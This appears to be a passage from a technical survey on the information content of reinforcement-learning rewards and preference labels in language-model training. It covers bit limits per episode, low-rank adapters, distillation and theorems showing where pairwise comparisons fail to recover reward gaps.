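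$$I(G; r \mid \text{history}) \;\le\; I(A; r \mid S, \text{history}) \;\le\; H(A)$$

If the advantage can take $B$ different values, an episode supplies at most $\log_2 B$ bits about the reward function. A group of $k$ pass-or-fail rewards supplies at most $k$ bits. A longer response or a larger model does not raise these limits.

The advantage also doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. *STRIDE* (2026), which derives the same 1-bit limit, points out that solutions with different logical errors all receive the same score. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different kind of algorithm could learn more from each episode, for example by learning to predict what it will observe in its environment.

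### Counting the bits in a training run

The same article uses the limit to estimate how much information a model has to store. In its experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, which gives at most about 320,000 bits at 1 bit per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, another DeepSeek model, trained on about 5.3 million episodes (10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each), so it received at most about 5.3 million bits.

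If rewards supply so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, which together form the adapter. The model then uses $W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, and the smallest possible rank is 1.

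Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and a rank-1 adapter for it has 3 million. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters to memorise random sequences of tokens, which have no pattern to learn, and found that the adapters could hold 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the 320,000 bits that the maths rewards could supply.

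In Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiments on maths, rank-1 adapters did as well as training all the weights. In supervised training on large datasets, low-rank adapters eventually fell behind, and those with lower rank fell behind sooner. The bit count predicts this difference. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports that adapters can also match full fine-tuning in RLHF.

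These results show that the useful change fits into 3 million parameters, but not that the model learned 1 bit per episode. The adapter would have been large enough whether the model learned 300,000 bits or 300. The count of 320,000 bits also assumes that every attempt supplies a full bit, which would require a 50% pass rate on every problem and no correlation between attempts.

The amount of information in the reward function also limits how much a model can learn from rewards. For a set of maths problems, the reward function consists mainly of the list of correct answers. If each answer were a whole number from 0 to 999, a list of 10,000 answers would hold at most about 100,000 bits, and the rewards could not reveal more than that about the list, however many attempts the model made.

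### Training with even fewer parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, randomly picks a few directions in which the weights can change and keeps those directions fixed. Training sets only how far the weights move in each direction, and all layers of the model can share the same few numbers. They used TinyLoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems. They also fine-tuned the model on worked solutions with the same number of parameters.

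| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 208 bits. The random directions contain no information about maths, and the researchers' choice among seven learning rates adds less than 3 bits. So the model that scores 91% differs from the one that scores 76% by at most about 211 bits from training. The training run had 90,000 episodes (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, and three passes through the data). The model kept less than one four-hundredth of the maximum information those episodes could have carried.

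Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that training mostly changed its style, for instance towards longer solutions. Consistent with this, the untrained model scored 76% on GSM8K in this experiment but 88.2% in the set-up they used for harder problems, so much of the improvement may come from how the model presents its answers. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that the change is small. An adapter with less than 0.5% of a model's parameters learned to imitate a version of the model that had gone through reinforcement learning. With only 100 problems, the adapter matched that version's accuracy on two maths tests.

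The most extreme results depend on the model. Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the TinyLoRA experiments with ten models. On MATH-500, a harder test, training four parameters with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 6.9 points, and training 256 raised it by 16.9. An ordinary adapter with 81 million parameters raised it by 28.5. But with four parameters or fewer, Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B improved by at most 1.9 points. A few hundred bits can therefore change some models' scores a good deal on some tests, but this doesn't measure how much models learn from reinforcement learning in general.

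Kulkarni and colleagues also replaced GRPO with a different search method. The new method tries a setting of the few parameters, counts how many of 256 problems the model solves, and uses all the counts so far to choose the next setting. On average over four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it overtook GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 attempts, whereas a typical GRPO run used 101,000. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it trained directly on the accuracy that the researchers then measured, and the gains were small (2.6 points on GSM8K, against 1.1 for GRPO). Even so, both methods learned from the same kind of pass-or-fail score, and the new method needed far fewer scores.

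### Bits per token

An episode may take thousands of tokens to produce its one reward. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord works out how this affects how efficiently a model gains information. For pretraining, he starts from the roughly 16 bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. A model that has learned a good deal about language can already partly predict the next token, so he estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

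For reinforcement learning, he considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for one attempt at a hard reasoning problem, and a million for the long software tasks that developers were starting to train on. Each attempt supplies at most 1 bit. He concludes that an hour of computation supplies between a thousand and a million times less information than it does in pretraining.

Ord checks the figure of 3 bits against GPT-4, which he takes to have about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ tokens of training data. At roughly 30 bits per parameter, the model has room for 3 bits per token. But 30 bits is the size of a parameter in computer memory, and a network can't use all of that to store what it has learned. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a small model to memorise random sequences, it held about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept no more than about 0.4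 bit per token. Thinking Machines Lab also gives a lower estimate of the information in typical training text, about 1 bit per token. These corrections make the gap several times smaller, but it is still a factor of thousands.

Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Developers can also give more than 1 bit per episode by scoring partial success. Bits also differ in usefulness. Knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded nearly always helps a model learn that task, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board helps very little. He still expects the low rate to matter, mainly by making models' new abilities narrower.

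### Partial credit and feedback on every token

A reward with $m$ levels can carry up to $\log_2 m$ bits. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of passing each test. If the reward is 1 only when all ten pass, the pass rate is 1 in 1,024 and the reward carries 0.011 bits per episode. If the reward is the number of tests passed, it carries 2.7 bits. A list of results for each test would carry 10 bits, although a policy gradient method that reduces the list to one number can't use all 10 bits.

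*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows that a strict threshold can discard much of a reward's information. The reward depended on how well an answer met a list of criteria, or rubric. With pass-or-fail scoring, only 21 of 6,000 answers received a reward, so the signal carried 0.034 bit per answer. Answers that had earned 92% of the rubric score got the same zero as bad ones. With graded rewards, 62% of answers received something. Knowing only whether a graded reward is zero gives up to 0.96 bit, before counting the differences between levels.

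Partial credit requires the developer to decide what counts as progress. A program that passes nine tests out of ten may be one small fix away from correct, or it may have skipped the only difficult part. The extra reward levels carry information about the scoring rule, which is more useful the more closely the rule matches the real goal.

Another way to raise the limit is to give feedback on every token. In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes a response, and a stronger model, called the teacher, assesses each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, uses this score for the token $y_t$:

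$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score is negative when the teacher gives a token a lower probability than the student did, and training then makes the student less likely to write that token. In one example, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that started the wrong line of reasoning. The final answer was wrong but drew no penalty, because it followed from what came before. A pass-or-fail reward would have treated all those tokens alike. With a score for each token, a response of $N$ tokens can supply information in proportion to $N$, while the limit on the information from a single final score is the same whatever the response's length.

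To compare reinforcement learning with distillation directly, the researchers first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on maths problems. They then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Because distillation also worked with fewer and shorter responses, they estimate that it needed 50 to 100 times less computation.

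Distillation still depended on reinforcement learning here, because the teacher had gained its knowledge that way and the student could only copy what the teacher had already found. Thinking Machines Lab similarly interprets the result as showing that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, while passing on a known strategy takes little computation.

Distillation is attractive when a good teacher already exists. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites figures from Qwen's developers, who brought a model to 67.6% on a maths competition test with 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. According to the article, the laboratories that use distillation in their leading models all justify it on the grounds that it gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning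 gives one number per attempt.

nrehiew's *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* discusses a form of distillation in which the model, given extra help, acts as its own teacher. This gives a much denser signal than checking the result does, but the signal is also noisier and more biased. Some of the tokens on which student and teacher differ most may reflect only a difference in style.

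Many programs produce detailed feedback without a teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a coding environment usually reports the error message and the failed test, but that ordinary training reduces this to one number.

### Whether reward bits are worth more

One can accept Ord's arithmetic but still argue that the total number of bits is a poor guide to how fast a model improves at a particular task. On this view, reinforcement learning supplies few bits, but nearly all of them concern success at the task, while most of the many bits from next-token prediction concern wording and other details that have little to do with it.

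Morris and colleagues propose a version of this to explain why 13 parameters were enough for reinforcement learning but not for supervised fine-tuning. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the solution's phrasing along with its method. In reinforcement learning, only the helpful features correlate with the reward, so over many attempts their effects add up while the effects of the rest tend to cancel out.

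Tan and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, once by supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO. At equal accuracy, the supervised version had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples as the GRPO version. They also planted secrets in some of the training data, placing each secret only in the answer. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none, because the policy rarely or never guessed a secret and so earned no reward for it. Rewards thus left out details that addition doesn't need, but for the same reason they could hardly teach the model a fact it would not guess.

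The reply remains a hypothesis. None of these studies measured what share of the bits in ordinary text bears on a given task, and the argument depends on that share. The comparison with worked solutions also changes both the training method and the source of the solutions. The supervised model learned from solutions it hadn't written, while the reinforcement learning model learned from its own attempts, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect the result. A cleaner test would fine-tune a model on its own successful attempts, with the same small number of parameters.

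Rewards contain noise, so the claim that reward bits are all about the task is also too strong. An attempt can fail because the model put a correct answer in the wrong format, or pass because of a lucky guess. Even when the score is right, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a response, including those that made no difference. Averaging out this noise takes many attempts.

On-policy distillation supplies far more bits than a final reward, and it was faster, so a large number of bits doesn't by itself hinder learning. In that experiment the teacher differed from the student only through its training on maths, which probably made most of the feedback relevant. The result is compatible with the view that relevance matters, but it counts against the idea that sparse feedback is better because it is sparse.

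The hypothesis explains why reinforcement learning can be quick with a well-trained model and nearly useless with an untrained one. A few relevant bits are enough to make a model use a skill it already has, but not to teach it a language from scratch. A model that never succeeds doesn't get even those few bits.

### A preference label and an episode compared

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe both a pass-or-fail reward and a preference label as a single bit per attempt. One bit is the maximum for both, if a label counts as feedback on a pair of responses, but they fall short of it for different reasons.

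A preference label loses information mainly because people disagree and make mistakes. At the agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers, a label carried roughly 0.36 bit about which answer was better. An episode carries less information when its result is predictable, which is the main limit on what it provides. It carries 0.36 bit if the policy passes about 7% or 93% of the time, and more at any rate in between. So on tasks of moderate difficulty, an episode usually carries more information about its target than a typical label does about what people want. On a task that the policy passes once in a thousand attempts, an episode carries about a thirtieth as much information as the label.

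Human preference labels and automatic scores differ much more in the effort they take than in the information they carry. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million scored attempts. If a person needed only one minute to compare two answers, the same number of labels would take nearly 90,000 hours, or about 44 years of full-time work. A program can score millions of attempts during training, as the policy writes them.

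Episodes still take computing time. In the software engineering experiments by Zhu and colleagues, one training step with Qwen3-14B took about 27 minutes on 32 GPUs and covered 512 attempts, or around 100 seconds of GPU time per attempt, including the update to the model. Longer tasks take more computing time, but the 1-bit limit stays the same.

The human work in reinforcement learning goes into the reward function. Somebody has to write the problems and find the correct answers, or write tests that accept every good program and reject every bad one. This is fairly easy for school maths, and each answer can be used to score 32 attempts or 32,000. Nobody can write such an answer or test for a letter of condolence. For tasks between these two, writing a good test can take longer than comparing many pairs of answers, so the test saves human work only if the policy makes enough attempts.

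If one labeller misjudges a pair, another may well get it right, and a reward model trained on thousands of labels can average out some of the errors. But a wrong entry in an answer key is used to score every attempt at that problem, and running the scoring program again repeats the error.

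## When comparisons can replace rewards and when they cannot

In some settings, enough preference labels can replace a reward function. In others, no number of labels is enough, because training depends on how much better one answer is than another, and the labels show only which one is better.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, give the main positive result. They assume that a single hidden reward function lies behind all the labels, and that the developer knows the link function, the rule that turns a reward gap into a probability of winning. In the Bradley-Terry model this is the logistic function. They then take an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and connect it to a program called the Preference-to-Reward Interface, which supplies rewards as follows:

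1. The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions and one fixed reference episode.
2. The algorithm finishes an episode and requests its reward.
3. If the remaining candidates nearly agree on how much better or worse the episode is than the reference, the interface returns that gap as the reward, and nobody has to compare anything.
4. If the candidates disagree, people compare the episode with the reference many times. The interface converts the win rate into a gap, returns the gap as the reward, and discards the candidates that fit the gaps collected so far badly.

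Suppose an episode beats the reference in 88 of 100 comparisons. Under the logistic link, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the interface returns a reward of about 2.

Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm then finds a nearly optimal policy in the same number of episodes as it would need with true rewards, as long as it can tolerate small errors in them. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most proportional to

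$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

Here $d$ measures how complex the set of candidate reward functions is, $g$ is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible gaps. The number of episodes does not appear, so if one algorithm needs ten times as many episodes as another but tolerates the same error, it needs no extra comparisons.

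*Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for policy gradient methods, again under the Bradley-Terry model. Its algorithm fits a reward function to comparisons and keeps it fixed through many steps of policy training, so the comparisons make up a small fraction of the data. Du and colleagues note that this agrees with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, where people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

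The guarantee can require many comparisons because of $\alpha$. The logistic curve flattens as gaps grow, so doubling the largest possible gap from 3 to 6 raises the bound on comparisons more than 300 times. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, since longer episodes allow larger gaps. They conjecture that a finer analysis would reduce it.

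The interface also needs independent judgments of the same pair of answers. Someone who compares the same pair 100 times will mostly repeat their first choice, so the developer needs many people, and the theorem then requires them all to share one reward function.

### What the noise reveals

The interface can turn an 88% win rate into a reward gap of 2 only because labellers make mistakes, and make fewer as the gap grows. Wang and colleagues use two small examples to show that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the labels have no noise or if the developer doesn't know the link function. In both examples, an agent chooses between a guaranteed middle outcome, worth 0, and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

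| Labels | Rewards that fit them (best, middle, worst) | Chance of the best outcome in the gamble | Average reward of the gamble | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better outcome always wins | 0.5, 0, −1 | 50% | −0.25 | Middle outcome |
| The better outcome always wins | 1, 0, −0.5 | 50% | +0.25 | Gamble |
| Win rates of 70%, 80% and 90.3% | 0.847, 0, −1.386 (logistic link) | 61% | −0.024 | Middle outcome |
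| Win rates of 70%, 80% and 90.3% | 0.2, 0, −0.3 (another link) | 61% | +0.005 | Gamble |

The win rates in the last two rows are for best against middle, middle against worst, and best against worst. Both reward functions reproduce all three win rates, so even unlimited labels can't settle which choice is right. (The published proof gives the best outcome a 39% chance and the worst 61%. The middle outcome is then better under both reward functions, so the table swaps the two figures, which makes the example work.)

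Language models don't choose between gambles in this way, but even noiseless labels wouldn't give RLHF enough information, because its best policy depends on how much the rewards of different responses differ.

Even with a correct noise model, comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every score for a prompt. This does no harm because the policy doesn't choose its prompts, so the constant shifts every policy's average reward by the same amount. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove more generally that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if one equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant that may differ between prompts. The multiplier must be the same for every prompt, so training needs rewards on a common scale across prompts.

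In the Bradley-Terry model, the noise in people's choices sets that unit. A reward gap of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time. If they read medical answers more carefully than poems, the better medical answer wins more often than the better poem for the same difference in value, and the reward model overstates the medical difference. Whitfill and Slocum describe a worse case. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct health advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important.

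They also object that real datasets usually contain only one label per pair, which isn't enough to measure a win rate. A reward model can still estimate win rates by pooling labels from many similar pairs, as logistic regression does, but the estimates then depend on how well it identifies similar pairs.

### A compromise that never comes first

Gap sizes also matter when a model can't treat every prompt separately. Suppose a model has three ways of answering maths problems. A quick method is best on two easy problems but fails on a third. A specialised method solves the third but fails on the other two. A careful method works on all three, but its answers take longer to read.

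| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the model could tell the three problems apart, it would use the quick method on the first two and the specialised method on the third, for a total of 3. Comparisons are enough to find this policy because it depends only on which method is best for each problem. But if the problems all look alike to the model, it has to use the same method for all of them, and the careful one is best.

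In noiseless comparisons, the quick method beats the careful method on two of the three problems and the specialised method on two of the three, so a reward model that can't tell the problems apart will score it highest. No algorithm can reliably correct this from these labels alone, because the labels would be the same if the careful method were worth 0.1 on every problem. The careful method would then total 0.3, and the quick method really would be best.

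Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example with this structure and then prove a much more general result. In their description, a language model learns a fixed set of skills, which they call circuits, during pretraining. Further training changes only which skill the model uses for which prompt. The model maps the prompt to an internal state, then picks a skill based on that state, possibly at random. They cite evidence, such as successful reinforcement learning on a single example, that further training mostly strengthens existing abilities.

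They make the labels as good as comparisons can be. For any prompt and any two skills, a labeller reports without error which response is more valuable. The algorithm may ask as many questions as it likes, choose them during training, and use unlimited computation. Even so, for every pretrained model and every training algorithm there is some way of assigning values to responses for which

$$\frac{\text{average value of the best model reachable by training}}{\text{average value of the trained model}} \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{|S|}$$

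where $|S|$ is the number of skills and $c$ is a fixed constant. The ratio is called distortion, a term from voting theory, where it measures how much value an election loses because ballots record only the order of the candidates. Here the prompts are the voters and the skills are the candidates. The result holds when there are far more prompts than skills or internal states, even if the values for each prompt must add up to 1.

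A case with 100 skills shows how the proof works. Zhao and colleagues divide the prompts into groups, ten in this case, so that whatever the model learns, each of its internal states contains about equally many prompts from every group. Skill 1 ranks first for prompts in group 1, skill 2 ranks first for prompts in group 2, and so on, with the remaining skills in a fixed order. The algorithm trains a model on all these rankings. In each internal state, that model must use at least one of the ten top-ranked skills no more than 10% of the time.

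The proof then assigns values that make this neglected skill matter most, without changing any of the rankings. For prompts in its group, the skill has nearly all the value, while for the other prompts all 100 skills have almost equal values of 0.01 each. The trained model averages at most about $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$. A model that always used the neglected skill would average $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$, nearly six times as much. An algorithm with access to the true rewards could have found this model.

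### When noise doesn't help

Zhao and colleagues accept that noise can make up for missing gap sizes, but they doubt that developers can count on it. Nobody can easily verify that mistakes become rarer with the gap in the way the model assumes. They also prove that comparisons can fail under another form of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response $i$ to response $j$ depends on the values $u_i$ and $u_j$ directly:

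$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{u_i}{u_i + u_j}$$

The worst-case loss then grows in proportion to the number of skills instead of its square root. The loss is larger because this second theorem drops the requirement that the values for each prompt add up to 1, not because of noise. Without that requirement, some prompts can matter far more than others.

Under this formula, win rates determine only the ratio of two values. Suppose the quick method is worth 0.9 and the careful method 0.1 on one prompt, while on another they are worth 0.001 and 0.009. People prefer the quick method 90% of the time on the first prompt and the careful method 90% of the time on the second. The labels are split evenly between the two methods, although the quick method is worth 0.901 in total and the careful method 0.109. Multiplying both values for the second prompt by 1,000 would make the careful method worth more in total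 without changing any win rate.

This is mathematically the logistic choice model, with a hidden score of $\log u$. Adding a constant to the scores for one prompt does no harm if the developer wants the highest average score, but it does if the developer wants the highest average $u$, because it multiplies $u$. People make the same choices in both cases, so their choices can't show which average to maximize. Wang and colleagues' positive result assumes that it is the average score.

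### Asking how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum reach a similar impossibility result with a shorter argument. Suppose training can produce either of two models. The first corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement the developer values at 100. The second improves the spelling and style of two other answers, improvements the developer values at 0.2 each. In pairwise comparisons, the second model wins on two of the three prompts.

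The proof needs only two prompts and two models, each of which is better on a different prompt. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better, but they disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. The theorem assumes that training can't reach a third model that is better on both prompts. It doesn't involve disagreement between labellers, because each set of labels expresses a single developer's preferences.

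Whitfill and Slocum measured how much better one answer was than another by asking five labellers how much they would pay to replace the one with the other. They collected over 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The payments were hypothetical, and the researchers divided each labeller's figures by that labeller's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. The labellers reported that naming a price took roughly 6 to 10% longer than choosing the better answer.

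Ordinary DPO has no place for a price $w$, so they replaced its loss with a squared error:

$$\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi}(x,y') - \beta\,\ell_{\pi}(x,y) - w\big)^2$$

The policy now learns to make the difference between the two log-ratios match the price of moving from $y$ to $y'$. They prove that, with complete and accurate prices, maximising the average of the resulting reward gives the model the developer most prefers.

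In the cleanest of their three experiments, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge which model they preferred overall. In the other two, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, once with simulated labels and once with the prices given by people.

| Test | DPO on choices | Training on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the model that the labeller prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
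| Human data: favours the preferred answer on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Human data: wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers | 3.8% | 5.9% |

In the first experiment, the two methods disagreed in 48 of the 401 cases. Training on prices was right in 92% of those cases and DPO in 33%, which is good evidence that people can give useful estimates of how much better one option is than another. In the same experiment, choices alone led to the right model more than four times out of five.

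The fine-tuning results are weaker. With simulated labels, a reward model supplied the exact gap for every pair, and training on those gaps gave a 50% higher average reward than DPO. Human labellers can't be that precise. With human prices, both methods stayed close to 50% on new pairs. The gain on Arena-Hard was 2.1 percentage points, from a very low base. Training on prices also used a different loss function from DPO, so some of the differences may come from the loss rather than the data.

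Whitfill and Slocum also offer evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, but it doesn't test the model. They observe that the prices cluster more tightly around zero than they would under a logistic distribution. The model describes how often people choose the better answer at a given gap, and doesn't restrict how gaps vary from pair to pair.

### Labellers who want different things

So far, all the labels have reflected one set of values. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study a single prompt and let each person value the possible answers differently, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person follows a Bradley-Terry model, preferring answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_1 - u_2))$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values that person gives the two answers. A larger $\kappa$ means fewer mistakes. The aim is to give people the highest value on average.

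Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer 1, valuing it at 0.2 and answer 2 at 0. The other 40% value answer 1 at 0 and answer 2 at 1. The average value is 0.12 for answer 1 and 0.40 for answer 2, so answer 2 is much better overall.

| Reliability $\kappa$ | Majority chooses answer 1 | Minority chooses answer 1 | Overall win rate of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 27% | 44% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.005% | 53% |

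The better answer wins when labellers are unreliable ($\kappa = 1$) but loses when they are reliable ($\kappa = 10$), although everyone's values are the same in both cases. At $\kappa = 1$ the logistic curve is nearly straight over the range of possible gaps, so a strong preference raises the win rate almost in proportion to its strength. At $\kappa = 10$ the curve has flattened, so the minority's strong preference counts for hardly more than the majority's weak one.

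Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person gives one label, every training method can lose a factor of at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

in the worst case, even with infinitely many people. This is 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$, 2.5 at $\kappa = 5$ and 5 at $\kappa = 10$. If one person's values lay behind all the labels, repeated comparisons would reveal the gaps and the loss would disappear. With one label each from people who differ, the developer sees only the mixture.

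The worst-case loss also depends on the training method. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that no alternative beats on average in comparisons, and its worst-case loss matches the formula. RLHF's worst-case loss is at least about $\kappa$ when the policy can move freely from the starting model, and can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ when the policy has to stay close. DPO has the same worst-case loss as RLHF in this analysis.

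### Why the theorems are compatible

| Result | What the labels reveal | What forces a trade-off | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main theorem | Gap sizes, through noise with a known link | Any choice between policies | Comparisons can replace rewards |
| Zhao and colleagues, noiseless labels | Order only | The model can't tell some prompts apart | The loss can grow with the square root of the number of skills |
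| Zhao and colleagues, noisy labels | Ratios of values for each prompt | The model can't tell some prompts apart | The loss can grow with the number of skills |
| Whitfill and Slocum | Order only | Training can't improve every prompt at once | No algorithm always finds the preferred model |
| Gölz and colleagues | Win rates across a mixed population | People want different answers | The loss can grow with the reliability of the labels |

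The negative results don't contradict Wang and colleagues' theorem, because its assumptions exclude those cases. The theorem requires a link function that is known, has a positive slope everywhere, and applies to one shared reward function. Wang and colleagues' example with noiseless labels and Zhao and colleagues' model both fail because many sets of reward gaps fit the same order.

Noise changes which of the three maths methods ranks first. If labellers follow the logistic model and the values in the table are their hidden scores, they prefer the careful method to the quick one 47.5% of the time on each easy problem and 69% of the time on the third. The careful method wins 54.7% of these comparisons overall, so even a reward model that can't tell the problems apart now ranks it first. If labellers' choices were less noisy, with gaps between scores counting 20 times as much, its win rate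 would drop to about 41% and the quick method would win again. A developer could still recover the gaps by analysing each problem's labels separately, but would need more labels.

The theorems also differ in their assumptions. Gölz and colleagues assume that the model can choose its answer to each prompt freely, so their result does not depend on limited capacity. Zhao and colleagues assume that all labellers agree. A real system can have both limited capacity and labellers who disagree.

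### Whether real models meet the worst cases

How much Zhao and colleagues' theorem matters in practice depends on how well models tell prompts apart. The full version replaces $\sqrt{|S|}$ with the smaller of $\sqrt{|S|}$ and

$$\frac{|Q|}{\sqrt{|Q|\,(\log|\Phi| + |Z|)} + |Z|}$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of prompts, $|Z|$ the number of internal states, and $|\Phi|$ the number of ways in which the model could learn to sort prompts into states. If the model had a separate state for every prompt, this expression would be at most one half, and the theorem would guarantee no loss at all.

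No model has a separate state for every possible prompt, since even two wordings of the same question count as different prompts. But the proof also needs an objective that depends on differences between prompts that the model can't distinguish, which it constructs by assigning prompts to groups at random. Real tasks have more structure. Similar maths problems usually call for similar methods, so a model that recognises the type of problem can avoid much of the loss. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible objective, but it doesn't estimate the loss on a typical one.

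Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of limited capacity in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that often backtracks to recheck or redo an earlier step. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro to classify the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten problems. In the great majority of cases, there was no error to correct. They conclude that the model can't detect when backtracking is necessary and has learned to do it nearly everywhere, much like the careful method in the example.

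Another explanation is that a reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalise unnecessary checking, so training put little pressure on the model to become selective, even if it could. A check that finds nothing can also be sensible, because the result isn't known beforehand.

Their second experiment tested whether preference labels would discourage backtracking. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten responses to each of 100 questions, 50 from each of two benchmarks. They then selected pairs of correct responses, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the labeller. When the pair consisted of the shortest response of each kind, Gemini 2.0 Pro preferred the one without backtracking in 56% to 78% of cases, depending on the benchmark and the instructions.

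A pass-or-fail reward would have scored both answers in each pair equally, so the result supports the claim that preference labels can discourage a useful habit that verifiable rewards do not penalise. But the labeller was a language model, and the experiment left out the cases where backtracking helps most, those where the careful answer is right and the direct one is wrong. Without knowing how common those cases are, we can't tell whether a full set of labels would favour or discourage backtracking.

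Whitfill and Slocum offer more direct evidence of trade-offs. During a DPO run, they tracked the loss on 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it was higher than at the start. Improvements on some prompts may have made others worse, but labelling errors would produce the same pattern. If labellers choose the worse answer 16% of the time, as the agreement rate for InstructGPT suggested, the loss on those examples should rise as the policy learns the true preferences. Only the other increases could be evidence of trade-offs.

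Even accurate gap sizes help only if the training algorithm uses them. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so a group with rewards of 0 and 100 produces the same advantages as a group with rewards of 0 and 0.2. This removes the common unit needed for trade-offs between prompts. *GOPO* (2026) raises a related concern about differences within a group, which is that GRPO relies on the sizes of the scores, while preference training mainly teaches a reward model to rank answers correctly.

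In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ran a small test of disagreement between people, using real ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured the results with ratings they had held back. The best single policy for the group that fared worst under NLHF would have given that group 1.28 times as much value as NLHF did. A new method that can give different groups different answers reduced this ratio to 1.08.

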